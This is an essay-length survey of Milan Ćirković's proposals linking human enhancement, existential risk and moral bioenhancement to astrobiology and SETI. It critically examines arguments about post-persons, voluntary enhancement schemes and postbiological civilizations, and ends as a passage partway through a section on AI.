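# Milan Ćirković on human enhancement as a question for astrobiology and future studies

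## What Ćirković proposed in 2017, and why he joins persons to civilizations

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise human capacities above their normal level, rather than to treat disease. The same intervention can count as either. Surgery that strengthens an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win races. That example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), whose other standard cases include cosmetic surgery, mood-altering drugs and genetic changes to lengthen life. Bioethicists have mostly considered such cases one user at a time, asking whether an athlete may take a drug, whether a doctor has to offer it, and whether it is fair to those who go without.

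Part of the debate concerns moral enhancement, which means improving people's moral judgment, motives or conduct. It is called moral bioenhancement when the means are biomedical. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that people cooperate badly in very large groups, while technology keeps increasing the damage one person can do. They concluded that without better moral dispositions, humanity risks "ultimate harm", their term for an event that makes worthwhile life on Earth forever impossible.

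Milan Ćirković came to these questions from astronomy. According to his biography at the Center for the Study of Bioethics in Belgrade, he is a research professor at the city's Astronomical Observatory and works on astrobiology (the study of life in the universe), global catastrophes and the philosophy of science. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom edited the anthology *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He has also written with the Belgrade bioethicist Vojin Rakić about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

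His proposal to join these interests appeared in 2017 in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics*, in a special section on "Enhancement and Goodness". Rakić and the philosopher John Harris guest-edited the section, and most of the contributions began as talks at a Belgrade conference in October 2015. Nearly all are about moral enhancement, and Rakić's introduction, *Enhancements* (2017), lists Ćirković's article as one of only two on enhancement in general. According to Rakić's summary, Ćirković grants that putting bioethics next to life after biology might look paradoxical, but argues that this is necessary to understand a passage from one kind of life to the other.

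### The theses and the method

Ćirković begins *Enhancing a Person, Enhancing a Civilization* (2017) by complaining that bioethicists have long discussed enhancement but neglected its "global, transgenerational, and even cosmological consequences". This is about half right. Persson and Savulescu, whom he cites, had been writing about the survival of the species for nine years. Bioethicists had also looked beyond existing treatments. The citation analysis *Discussions on Human Enhancement Meet Science* found that the most prominent papers on enhancement dealt with speculative technologies and none with existing ones. But the cosmological part of the complaint stands, because a bioethicist can speculate freely about a drug and still think only about the person who takes it.

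Ćirković argues that concern with enhancing individuals extends naturally to concern with enhancing civilization, that a similar growth of complexity is going on throughout the universe, and that searching for the outcomes of that growth has bioethical merit.

The main outcome Ćirković has in mind is a postbiological civilization, one whose members or main thinking systems no longer depend on evolved biology. He deliberately doesn't define the term more strictly. The loose definition covers human minds copied into computers, human-machine hybrids and whatever an alien species may have turned into, but it also makes it hard to tell when a civilization has become postbiological.

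The method combines assessing present trends with searching the sky for cases where the transition has already happened. The assessment is both descriptive (where is technology taking human capacities?) and prescriptive (where should it take them?). The search brings in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, so the article's first reference is to KIC 8462852, a star whose odd dimming astronomers had just reported.

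Astronomical evidence bears on humanity's future only through the Copernican principle, the presumption that our place, time and history are typical unless there is evidence otherwise. If humanity's future is typical, older civilizations elsewhere would show roughly where enhancement leads. Ćirković treats whether it is typical as a question for the program to answer rather than a starting assumption, which is wise because any inference from other civilizations to ours depends on it.

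Ćirković had joined the two subjects before. His *Against the Empire* (2008) discusses future posthuman society together with the advanced civilizations that may already exist in the Galaxy. Bostrom had named a population of about 10<sup>12</sup> persons as one mark of a posthuman society. Ćirković allowed that this might be a useful benchmark for the descendants of mammals, but cautioned that an alien species might gain as much control over its environment with far fewer members, and that a "hive mind" would have only one. A hive mind would be both a person and a civilization, but in all other cases the step from one to the other has to be explained.

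### From the person to the civilization

Ćirković presents enhancement as a progression to larger and larger scales, which he illustrates with a diagram. It starts where bioethicists start, with technologies that improve a particular person. As such improvements spread, they change the groups and institutions that people make up, and eventually it makes sense to ask whether the civilization as a whole has gained new capacities. He expects instabilities between one scale and the next, and decisions made early in the process can have very long-lasting effects. He therefore raises the matter now, while the technologies are mostly crude or imaginary.

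Ćirković takes the idea, and the word "autoevolution", from the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, citing his long essay *Summa Technologiae* and two of his novels. Autoevolution means that a species takes deliberate control of its own further evolution. Because the term describes a species rather than a single person, it makes the step from persons to civilizations look easy. But a patient who takes a memory drug decides for one body, while a species may redesign itself without anyone deciding that it should, through the combined choices of a very large number of patients, parents, companies and governments.

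Ćirković's article only outlines the instabilities and the lasting early decisions, but other writers have supplied plausible examples of both. In *The fragility of moral traits to technological interventions*, Fabiano considers enhancement that changes higher-order desires, or what people want to want. People who come to want certain motives will tend to protect and strengthen them, so the change is prone to reinforce itself and become irreversible. If many people took the first, clumsy version of such a treatment, their descendants might live with the results for centuries.

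*What Is Space Bioethics?* (Balistreri, 2026) describes a more political kind of instability, in which settlers on another planet have had their genes altered to tolerate radiation and low gravity. Each enhancement is defensible on its own because the settlers need it to survive. But the changes compound over generations and could divide the civilization, because the settlers may come to see themselves as a separate species, with different values and little sympathy for people on Earth. Balistreri thinks war between the two populations would then be a real danger.

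### Where the step can fail

The meaning of the first thesis depends on the word "naturally". Ćirković could mean that anyone who cares about enhancing persons has reason to care what enhancement does to civilization. He could also mean, more strongly, that better persons will tend to make a better civilization. The progression in his diagram suggests the stronger claim, which does not follow, because a whole need not share the properties of its parts.

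Enhancements improve particular capacities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry stresses, and they come with trade-offs. Faster reflexes may help a military pilot in combat but make an airline pilot more likely to err. Teams, families and communities can face similar trade-offs. Even to say that a change enhances one person is to predict that its gains will outweigh its losses in the life that person actually leads.

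Even if the bet succeeds for everyone, people can still fail to coordinate. The best short demonstration comes from the same special section. In *Modeling the Social Dynamics of Moral Enhancement*, Sandberg and Fabiano (2017) simulated a society of 100 agents who can change their own social preferences, as if by taking a drug. Each agent puts weight *a* on its own payoff *S* and weight *b* on the other player's payoff *O*, and its satisfaction is *aS* + *bO*. A pure altruist has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and a "prosocial" agent weighs both at one half. In each of 5,000 rounds, every agent plays ten games against random partners, then compares itself with others and moves its weights partway toward those of agents who seem to be doing better.

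The textbook payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma show how copying the most satisfied person can go wrong. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A prosocial agent rates mutual cooperation at 3 and being exploited at 2.5, because it takes some pleasure in the exploiter's 5. A selfish exploiter rates the outcome at 5. Anyone who copies the most satisfied person they can see will therefore copy the exploiter, and once everyone has done so, each gets only 1 point.

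In the simulation, populations playing this game swung between mostly cooperating and mostly defecting. Sandberg and Fabiano conclude that when individuals each maximize their own satisfaction, everybody's satisfaction can fall. Their other results are more favorable to Ćirković. With randomly generated games, and with the poorest 5 percent of agents replaced each round, the population reliably reached a prosocial state. Yet they suspect that the realistic replacement rate is below 5 percent and quite possibly below 1 percent. At that rate no single state is stable, unless the only modifications people can get are prosocial or individualistic ones. The agents also lack memory and reputations, which real societies rely on heavily, so the model is little help in estimating how likely a bad outcome is. It does show that we can't safely infer a successful society from satisfied individuals.

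A defender of moral enhancement could fairly object that the agents who turned selfish were never enhanced. But Sandberg and Fabiano also discuss a difficulty, left out of their model, that arises even when everyone becomes kinder. Groups that cooperate most among themselves tend to cooperate least with other groups. In the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis's model of how cooperation evolved, a population that cooperates but isn't hostile to outsiders loses whenever it meets one that does both. So a world of morally enhanced nations might fight harder, and a single gentle nation might not last. This is probably the most serious objection to the stronger claim, because it applies even if each person has improved.

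Agar and McDonald (2017), in *Human Enhancement and the Story of Job*, raise a different concern. They worry about transformative change, which significantly alters the value people place on their own experiences or achievements. In the Bible, Job loses his children, and God later gives him new ones who are more beautiful and more intelligent. Looking back, Job might judge that he was better off, but he would almost certainly have refused the exchange if someone had proposed it while his first children were alive. Agar and McDonald argue that too much enhancement similarly threatens much of what makes our lives valuable, especially our relationships with other people.

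The same problem applies to whole civilizations, where it is worse. A postbiological civilization might completely approve of how it came about, but its approval would be very weak evidence that present humans should follow, since the transition would also have produced the standards behind that approval. Søren Holm, in a commentary that Rakić summarizes, asks how anyone can model a future whose inhabitants have values and powers beyond our comprehension. Holm was writing about Sandberg and Fabiano's simulation, but the question applies with more force to a program that covers the whole Galaxy.

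Ćirković has the beginnings of an answer on coordination. He expects instabilities between scales, so a society of enhanced people that fails to cooperate would not surprise him. In *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, Rakić and Ćirković (2016) traced much of the difficulty of dealing with climate change to a lack of coordination and recommended voluntary moral enhancement as a remedy. The hive mind of 2008 would not have this problem, but Rakić and Ćirković are so worried about totalitarianism that they could hardly welcome that solution for humans.

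Ćirković is much weaker on the value of what enhancement might destroy. In a note, he dismisses critics such as Francis Fukuyama and Leon Kass as waging a "neo-Luddite rear guard fight" against technology, creativity and freedom. Even if that answers Fukuyama, it does not answer Agar and McDonald, who object only to excessive enhancement. He only sketches how a gain at one scale passes to the next, what would count as an enhanced civilization, and who would be entitled to judge.

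The modest version of the first thesis still holds, and the objections even support it. If good choices by individuals can add up to a bad result for everyone, bioethicists who look only at individuals will miss that result. The search for other civilizations does not require the stronger version, only that some species make the transition, whether or not they are better for it. The stronger version matters for deciding whether humans should want to make the transition too.

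### Reception

No full-length reply to the 2017 article seems to exist. Five of the seven main articles in the special section were printed with a commentary, but Ćirković's was not. In his introduction, Rakić describes Ćirković's argument without criticizing it. Balistreri's article, which discusses enhanced settlers drifting away from the rest of humanity, is probably the closest work in current bioethics to what Ćirković asked for, but none of its 37 references is to him. Balistreri is responding instead to the philosopher Konrad Szocik, who holds that space raises only extreme versions of problems already familiar on Earth. The lack of replies is not evidence against Ćirković's proposal, but it does mean that nobody has tested the argument at length in print, and that the objections above come from people who were writing about something else.

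Ćirković and his co-authors have done most of the further work themselves. Ćirković's *Post-postbiological evolution?* (2018) considers what might follow the postbiological stage. He argues that in a broad class of scenarios the trend reverses and civilization merges back into its natural surroundings, until its cultural products are indistinguishable from nature. Such a civilization would be hard to find with a telescope. Janković, Katić and Ćirković (2022) ask how closely evolution on other Earth-like planets, most of them much older than ours, should resemble evolution here.

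## The ethical arguments: voluntary moral enhancement and a duty to search for other minds

In his 2017 program, Ćirković assumes that changes in people can matter a great deal to a whole civilization. He and Rakić had defended a version of that assumption a year earlier. They argued that humanity may have to choose between extinction, tyranny and becoming morally better, and that only the last is worth choosing.

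### Three attractors

Rakić and Ćirković are especially worried about catastrophes that a few people could cause. A terrorist group or an apocalyptic cult might make a new pathogen in a basement laboratory, which is far easier to hide or move than most nuclear weapons installations. Rakić and Ćirković see no way to prevent this without drastically expanding surveillance. Slower dangers require coordination. If geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, turned out to be the only way to stop runaway warming, governments would need much more unity and enforcement power than they have now. Surveillance and coordination on this scale would both reduce freedom.

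Such controls might also be permanent. Rakić and Ćirković expect a future totalitarian state to be more stable than the historical ones. Tiny sensors could eliminate private space, and a regime could use genetic screening to suppress critics. Following the economist Bryan Caplan, they add that radical life extension would probably help dictators more than dissidents, because there is no succession crisis if the ruler doesn't die.

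Rakić and Ćirković conclude that possible futures tend toward three "attractors", or outcomes that many different paths lead to: extinction, totalitarian control and post-personhood. A post-person is a being of higher moral status than present humans. They think this status requires both intelligence and reliably acting on sound moral reasoning, which humans often fail to do. They use "attractor" loosely and don't derive the three outcomes from a model, so the list may well be incomplete. For example, liberal societies might survive for a long time with partial surveillance, better vaccines and some luck.

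Rakić and Ćirković want people to reach post-personhood by choice, through education as well as biomedical means. They think acceptable enhancement would help people take a longer view in their decisions and respect each other's liberty more. They regard freedom as an essential part of being human, so a state that removes it to save humanity has already done some of the harm it set out to prevent.

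### Compulsion and the freedom to fall

Persson and Savulescu took the opposite view in 2008, writing that safe moral enhancements should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water". As Gibson explains in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020), they reasoned that the people most likely to cause ultimate harm are the least likely to volunteer, so a voluntary program could miss them. Persson and Savulescu have since moved away from this position, but another writer has taken it further. *Compulsory moral bioenhancement should be covert* (2018), an example of what Rakić and Ćirković fear, argues that a compulsory program would be a public health measure and that it would be morally preferable to give people the enhancement without their knowledge.

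John Harris makes a more fundamental objection, also on grounds of freedom. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) quotes John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that if people cannot do wrong, doing right is no longer a choice and there is no virtue in it. He would not wish to trade freedom for survival, though he concedes that he might lack the courage when the time came.

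Making enhancement voluntary does not fully answer Harris's objection. A treatment that rules out wrongdoing takes away the freedom to fall, whether a person volunteers for it or the state forces them to take it. Rakić and Ćirković's post-person, who always does what she believes to be right, seems to have lost that freedom. They could reply that she is still able to do wrong but never wants to.

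Persson and Savulescu made a more general reply in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*. If people can be free even though prior causes settle everything they do, enhancement only changes those causes so that people more often do what they think good, as a morally perfect person already would. If freedom requires that prior causes do not settle everything, then freedom itself prevents any treatment from being fully effective. This is a good answer to the claim that enhancement as such destroys freedom. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to make enhancement compulsory for the sake of safety, because in the second case even a treatment given to everyone would leave some danger.

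Harris would rather rely on education and general cognitive enhancement. He points out that foolishness can cause disasters as well as malice can, and that faster science could bring vaccines and ways to deflect asteroids. Persson and Savulescu (2012), in *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, doubt that education can work in time, since 2,500 years of moral teaching have improved conduct far less than science has improved technology. They also admit that morally imperfect people would have to administer any enhancement. This is a problem for every program, but it is much worse for a compulsory one because nobody can refuse a badly designed treatment.

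### The opt-out scheme

Rakić had earlier proposed rewarding people who volunteer for moral enhancement with tax reductions, housing allowances and similar benefits. In *A Future Political Framework for Moral Enhancement*, Rakić and Ćirković (2021) object that this plan pressures everyone else to enroll. They propose making enhancement the default for citizens. Those who opt out would lose privileges, with worse job prospects, lower tax reductions and fewer retirement benefits. The same rules would apply to politicians.

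The scheme would operate in a minimal state, which only protects its citizens. People who reject enhancement could form their own associations and live by their own rules, and voluntary bodies of ethicists, not the government, would design the programs. Rakić and Ćirković claim that the scheme therefore neither coerces nor nudges people.

This is hard to accept, because if enhanced citizens pay 20 percent tax and unenhanced citizens pay 30 percent, the pressure is the same whether the lower rate is a reward for joining or the higher one a penalty for leaving. Changing the default adds to the pressure, and setting a default is a standard example of a nudge. It is also unclear how a state that only protects people would have housing allowances to withdraw. The associations might supply them, and then a person who left one could join another on better terms. That would answer much of the worry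 about coercion, but it would also give people less reason to accept enhancement.

Rakić and Ćirković expect the risk of ultimate harm to fall significantly if enough opponents don't bother to opt out, if those who do never organize, or if their associations have little influence. These conditions make sense for dangers that depend on majorities, but a few people with a basement laboratory could cause such harm without having any influence.

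### What voluntary uptake could achieve

The effect of voluntary moral enhancement depends heavily on who declines it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a million people each have an independent 1 in 100 million chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. The expected number of catastrophes is then 0.01 a year, or one a century, and the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − *e*<sup>−1</sup>, about 63 percent.

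Suppose that 90 percent of these people accept a fully effective enhancement. If accepting it has nothing to do with how dangerous a person is, a tenth of the danger remains and the risk over the century falls to 1 − *e*<sup>−0.1</sup>, about 9.5 percent. But if all the danger came from the people who decline, the risk stays at 63 percent. In general, the risk is 1 − *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>, where *s* is the share of the original danger that comes from those who decline. When that share is one half, the risk is about 39 percent.

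In a note, Rakić and Ćirković say they don't guarantee safety from such threats, only that moral bioenhancement might make them significantly less likely. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands complete safety. But Persson and Savulescu argue for compulsion on the grounds that dangerous people are the ones who decline, and if that is largely true, the reduction could be very small. Nobody can measure who would refuse, because the treatment doesn't exist.

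The answer probably differs from one risk to another. Climate change results from the ordinary choices of very many people, so a program that improved most of them might help a lot even if the worst refused. The lone bioterrorist in a basement laboratory is the harder case, and that threat is what made mass surveillance seem necessary. Unless nearly all the dangerous people accepted enhancement, an enhanced society would still have to watch the rest. So voluntary enhancement might reduce the need for surveillance without removing it, and the third attractor is less of an alternative to the second than Rakić and Ćirković suggest.

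Gibson offers the best argument on their side. Vaccination protects even people who refuse it, because an infection dies out when it meets few susceptible hosts. Gibson proposes that bad behavior spreads in a similar way, citing research in which rudeness spread between people within organizations. If enough people accepted enhancement, those who declined would "catch" less bad behavior and more good behavior, and *s* would shrink without compulsion. Mass murder is very different from rudeness, though. Gibson grants that herd immunity would not directly stop a small group bent on destruction, so police and counterterrorism would still have to. He also allows that the share of people who must accept enhancement could be so high that only compulsion would reach it.

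All of this assumes that enhancement never makes anyone more dangerous. Torres (2017), in *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks*, argues that it could reduce the threat from some kinds of malicious agents while making other kinds worse. Even a few such cases would matter in the invented example. If one in a thousand of the 900,000 people who accept became a thousand times as dangerous, those 900 people would add 0.009 expected catastrophes a year to the 0.001 from the people who declined, and the risk over the century would return to 63 percent. Torres concludes that moral bioenhancement should be either compulsory or unavailable to the public, which would rule out a voluntary program.

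Fabiano (2018), in *Probing the risks of moral enhancement*, is more hopeful. He repeats his and Sandberg's warning about conflict between cooperative groups, but considers moral enhancement extremely desirable if a suitable theory of virtue guides it, partly because such a theory would keep different traits in balance. He can therefore share Rakić and Ćirković's goal while denying that a person's consent makes the treatment safe for everyone else.

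### Should humans defer to post-persons?

Even a completely successful program raises the question of how post-persons would treat the remaining humans. Nicholas Agar argued in 2013 that we should not create post-persons. Rakić and Ćirković report that he generalizes from practices most people accept, such as feeding carrots, which have no moral status, to rabbits, and experimenting on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. It seems that beings of higher status may sacrifice beings of lower status, so post-persons might be entitled to sacrifice us.

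Rakić and Ćirković reply that morally enhanced beings would presumably feel a duty not to harm those who had made their existence possible. They argue that humans already have moral inhibitions against wiping out species of lower status, and that post-persons should have stronger ones. This offers some reassurance about extermination but much less about Agar's actual examples, because someone can oppose the extinction of rhesus monkeys and still approve of experiments on them.

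Rakić and Ćirković then make a bolder argument, which would apply even if post-persons did decide to destroy humanity. They argue that morally enhanced persons make better moral judgments than mere persons, and that post-persons are morally enhanced by definition, so we have a duty to accept what post-persons consider morally preferable. On this view, if post-persons judged that humanity should end, that judgment would be morally superior to our wish to go on living. Rakić and Ćirković infer that we have a duty to create such beings, because we ought to help bring about a more moral world.

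The first part of this argument is valid, but the conclusion about obeying post-persons does not follow. A being that generally judges better than humans could still be wrong on a particular question, just as chess grandmasters sometimes blunder, and nobody could correct a mistaken decision to exterminate humanity after it was carried out. For the conclusion to follow, Rakić and Ćirković would have to define post-persons as beings who never err, at least on matters of this importance. But then nobody could tell whether a given being was one. If a supposedly enhanced being announced a plan to exterminate humanity, that would be good evidence that the enhancement had failed.

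Rakić and Ćirković's definition of higher status has a related problem. It relies heavily on always acting as one believes one should, which a consistent fanatic also does. The definition also requires a superior understanding of moral issues, which excludes the fanatic in theory, but designers would have to use their own inferior understanding to recognize a superior one.

The argument also fits badly with the rest of their article. They reject compulsory enhancement because they think freedom matters too much to give up, even for survival. Yet they would have humans accept a post-person's decision on whether humans may live, which is a more complete submission than anything they fear from the state. If the post-person decided that we may not, post-personhood would lead to the human extinction it was supposed to prevent.

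So Rakić and Ćirković can agree with Agar that post-persons might be justified in sacrificing humans, while rejecting his view that this is a reason not to create them. Other philosophers who replied to Agar in the same journal issue were divided. Robert Sparrow thought post-persons imaginable but undesirable, Michael Hauskeller thought them unlikely but not undesirable, and Persson and Thomas Douglas thought them both imaginable and desirable.

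Fabiano also argues that people have an interest in living in a better society themselves. If radically altered successors live there instead, that interest is at best partly satisfied, however good the successors are. This concern doesn't depend on anyone behaving badly, and present humans may reasonably give it some weight even if an impartial observer would prefer the successors.

### Unique values or shared ones

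Post-persons need not come from Earth. *Enhancing a Person, Enhancing a Civilization* (2017) sketched a moral argument for looking elsewhere, which Ćirković and Katić developed in *Extraterrestrial intelligence and moral standing* (2022). They start from the premise that creating anything of value uses up low-entropy resources, roughly matter and energy that can still do useful work. They argue that we should search whether human values are unique in the universe or other beings can create them too.

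If human values are unique, protecting humanity becomes one of the most important ethical tasks. That requires learning about asteroids, nearby supernovas and possibly hostile aliens, and estimating how many cosmic resources our descendants could turn into things of value before rivals take them. If other beings can create the same values, perhaps more efficiently or in some sense better than we do, they become a source of moral guidance. Humans might even adopt different values after long deliberation, which Ćirković and Katić compare to a free and sincere religious conversion.

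Humans could share some values with other species and not others, so the choice between unique and shared values is too simple. This only slightly weakens the argument, because both reasons to search could then apply in part. A bigger problem is that the argument from unique values mostly supports other kinds of research, such as asteroid surveys, which protect humanity whether or not anyone else exists. SETI helps only through what it can reveal about rivals, and someone who seriously feared rivals might spend the money on defenses or on staying quiet. Ćirković and Katić think silence is of little use, because a sufficiently advanced civilization could detect us anyway.

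The possibility of shared values also affects the 2016 argument, in which Rakić and Ćirković consider extinction uniquely terrible partly because it would destroy all the value that humanity and its descendants could ever create. If others can create the same value, human extinction is still a disaster for humans, but less value is lost overall. This particular reason for making great sacrifices to save ourselves therefore becomes weaker as the prospects of finding moral guides improve.

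### Moral education from other civilizations

Ćirković and Katić give their main argument in numbered steps:

1. Seeking moral education is laudable.
2. Morally superior post-persons, if they are possible, could educate us by communicating with us.
3. Some fraction of them, greater than zero, is extraterrestrial.
4. SETI is how we can communicate with those.
5. Therefore, supporting SETI is laudable.

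They modeled this argument on Rakić's earlier argument for creating post-persons, except that here evolution creates them. They note that this may be safer, because many light-years would separate us from any enhancement that went badly wrong. Contact might also teach humans how to produce their own post-persons with fewer accidents.

Few people will dispute the first step. Ćirković and Katić regard the second as essentially a matter of definition, but being morally superior doesn't make someone able to teach us. *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists it is unable to recognize humans* (2022) describes a thought experiment in which aliens of superior intelligence do not see humans as intelligent. Rakić and Katić argue in *Extraterrestrial and Other to Humans Unobservable and Incomprehensible Forms of Cognition* (2025) that some forms of cognition and morality may be beyond human comprehension.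 If so, we might learn little from the most advanced beings.

For the third step, Ćirković and Katić argue that a fraction of zero would mean either that post-persons are impossible or that only Earth can produce them, and they compare the latter view to creationism. They mention in a note that post-persons might be possible everywhere but not have arisen yet, which they consider unlikely given the size and age of the universe. Elsewhere in the article they also argue that the civilizations we could detect are probably morally superior to us, a claim that depends on astronomical evidence. The fourth step requires the teachers not only to exist but to be close enough to reach. We would wait at least 2,000 years for an answer to a question sent 1,000 light-years away. A search might instead pick up a message already sent, or just the waste heat of distant machinery, from which we would learn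 no ethics.

If a message does arrive, humans will have to judge its moral content with the judgment they already have, which was also the problem with deferring to post-persons. But education doesn't require deference. A student can follow a proof that she could never have found, and a person can be persuaded by a moral argument that nobody on Earth had thought of. Ćirković and Katić's comparison with conversion supports this, since they insist that conversion has to be free and follow much conversation. This improves on the 2016 argument, in which post-persons' better judgment was enough to oblige us.

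Ćirković and Katić conclude only that supporting SETI is laudable. An act can be laudable without being a duty, and their argument doesn't compare SETI with other uses of the same money. They also praise any activity with a non-zero chance of leading to contact with morally superior beings, which would include some very poor ways to spend money.

In their abstract, they nevertheless announce "a moral duty to search for other intelligent beings". In the article itself, they decline to claim that we always have a duty to seek moral education, because other duties might take priority. They say that establishing a duty would need more careful analysis, but in the next sentence they already call it a collective responsibility of the highest order. The analysis would have to cover costs, the chance of success and what we owe to future people. In *Is Searching for Extraterrestrial Intelligence Irrational?*,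 a 2021 PSETI Seminar talk at Pennsylvania State University, the speaker argued that the search requires committing to an irrational choice and raises questions about our obligations to future generations. Someone who accepted that argument could still admire the people who search, but would be unlikely to agree that everyone has a duty to support them.

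## Arguments from present trends: postbiological civilization and artificial intelligence

Anyone who searches for extraterrestrial minds needs some idea of what they might have become. Ćirković bases his on trends on Earth. In *Enhancing a Person, Enhancing a Civilization*, he asks how far human enhancement can go and expects it to lead to a fully postbiological civilization.

### The Intelligence Principle

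Ćirković thinks people will go on enhancing themselves after they accept gene therapy and memory drugs, although the trend could stop there. His reason is the Intelligence Principle, which the historian of science Steven Dick proposed in 2003. Dick holds that the central driving force of cultural evolution is the effort to maintain and improve knowledge and intelligence, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". He thinks artificial intelligence may come to dominate all the other technologies that change cultures. Civilizations much older than ours would have had ample time for this, so he suspects that machines are now the predominant intelligence in the universe.

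The principle is easiest to believe where there is competition. If one of two rival companies adopts a cleverer machine, the other has to follow or lose, so such machines spread even if most people dislike them. A species with no rivals, or one under a single strong government, could decide to stop adopting them. In *The Postbiological Universe*, Dick (2006) also concedes that we understand cultural evolution poorly, even our own, and can't predict where it will lead. Even if he means only that the details are unpredictable, someone who doesn't understand a process can't be very sure of its direction.

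### Life after the genetic lottery

Ćirković and Bradbury (2006), in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, suggest that postbiological evolution might be a seventh "megatrajectory" in the history of life. They borrow the term from Andrew Knoll and Richard Bambach, who divide evolution on Earth into six megatrajectories, from the origin of life to the appearance of intelligence and technology, each of which had to happen before the next could. The seventh would be set off partly by machines at least as intelligent as evolved beings. Evolution would then stop being mainly Darwinian, because a civilization would choose its own changes and pass them on directly instead of waiting for useful mutations to spread.

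For individuals, this would end the "genetic lottery", in which children get a random mixture of their parents' genes. Parents who select embryos already reduce the randomness a little, and a digital mind would not be subject to it at all. Digital minds could also copy themselves, which Ćirković expects to unsettle ideas as basic as parenthood. If a woman whose mind runs on a computer starts a second copy, the copy begins life as an adult with all her memories, including that of marrying her husband. She caused it to exist, as a mother does, but she has nothing to teach it.

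Sociobiology explains social behavior by natural selection. Parents care for their children, for example, because children carry their genes. That explanation fails for minds without genes, so Ćirković suggests that we will need a "post-sociobiology". He and Bradbury had already concluded that territoriality and the drive to expand lose their relevance after biology. This seems too quick, because if some digital minds copy themselves more readily than others, they will soon outnumber the rest, which is natural selection again. A few expansionists at the start might be enough to make the drive to expand common.

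### One shared aim and no definition

Forecasts that can't rely on the old biological drives need another basis, and Ćirković and Bradbury choose computing. They assume that advanced civilizations tend to maximize the efficiency of their information processing, however much they differ in biology and culture. They admit that this is the most controversial of their eight assumptions. They defend it by arguing that such civilizations will end up pursuing either pleasure or achievement, and will want as much efficient computation as possible for both. But these are not the only two options, since a civilization might mainly want to preserve what it has. Humans also use computers for almost everything without making efficient computing their chief aim.

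Ćirković and Bradbury also decline to define an advanced civilization more precisely, because they expect postbiological life to be at least as diverse as biological life and probably much more so. In *Macroengineering in the Galactic Context*, Ćirković repeats this almost word for word and adds that it makes little difference whether these civilizations are computers or merely have them.

Vagueness makes the theory hard to test, though it is sensible to avoid a definition based on human technology, which might exclude most of what is out there. If astronomers found biological aliens with excellent computers, and also a society of machines with no interest in computing, Ćirković could count the aliens as a success and dismiss the machines as outside the "mainstream". Neither discovery would count against him. In a footnote, he and Bradbury suggest defining an advanced civilization as one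 that is immune, as a community, to every kind of natural catastrophe. This is more precise, but astronomers could not observe such immunity through a telescope, and a biological civilization might have it too.

### Where efficient computers would go

The assumption about computing is still enough to predict where civilizations would settle. Processing information costs energy, and the minimum cost rises with temperature. With an amount of energy Δ*E*, a computer at temperature *T* can process at most

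*I*<sub>max</sub> = Δ*E* / (*k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2)

bits, where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. Halving the temperature doubles the limit. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits. At 2.7 kelvins, the temperature of the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, the same joule is enough for about 110 times as many.

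Inside the Galaxy, starlight keeps solid bodies warmer than that, but it weakens toward the edge. Far enough out, nearly all the stars are closer to the center, so starlight falls as 1/*R*², where *R* is the distance from the center. A body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so its temperature falls as 1/√*R* and the computation possible per joule rises as √*R*. Moving four times as far out doubles the efficiency. Exploding stars also have very little effect beyond about 49,000 light-years from the center, almost twice the Sun's distance.

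Ćirković and Bradbury consider the outer Galaxy's shortage of heavy elements an advantage for advanced civilizations, though it might hinder building. Stars make heavy elements by burning hydrogen, and most of the energy escapes into space. A civilization that found the hydrogen unburned could fuse it under control and use the energy itself. Farther out, matter eventually becomes too thin, so they expect advanced civilizations to be most common in a ring around the edge of the Galaxy. They imagine these civilizations as compact city-states rather than empires, and predict that radio searches near the Sun will find nothing. A better test would be to look for huge engineering works at the edges of nearby spiral galaxies.

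The argument is clever but neglects the heat that computers produce. A computer has to radiate away the energy it uses, and it can stay cold only if its surface is large enough. A shell that used all the light of a star like the Sun and stayed at 10 kelvins would need a radius of about 1,500 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A much smaller shell would be much warmer, and moving it to the edge of the Galaxy would hardly cool it. A civilization could avoid this problem by computing very slowly. "Optimized" computation could mean either the most computation per joule, which the edge suits, or the fastest computation, for which it offers little advantage.

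### A stage that may not last

By 2018 Ćirković thought that the postbiological stage might end with civilization merging back into nature. He compared this path to an expanding Klein bottle, a closed surface with no separate inside and outside, because a civilization that seems to be leaving nature ends up back in it. He and Bradbury had mentioned a similar idea in 2006, crediting the science fiction writer Karl Schroeder with suggesting that advanced civilizations will transfer their thinking into their environment.

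The revision makes the forecast harder to test. Under the 2006 version, astronomers could hope to find something at the edges of galaxies. But if old civilizations come to look like nature, astronomers would see the same sky whether those civilizations had all merged with nature or had never existed. The postbiological stage also becomes a less useful guide to our future, because the oldest civilizations may already have left it.

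### Do earlier forms survive?

Ćirković's latest discussion of AI is in *The penalty of Adams* (2026), a review of two books. In it he defends transhumanism, which he defines very broadly as the view that people can rationally improve the human condition. One of the books is *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023) by the poet and critic Adam Kirsch. Kirsch likens radical environmentalists who would welcome human extinction to transhumanists who would welcome our replacement, since both look forward to a world without us.

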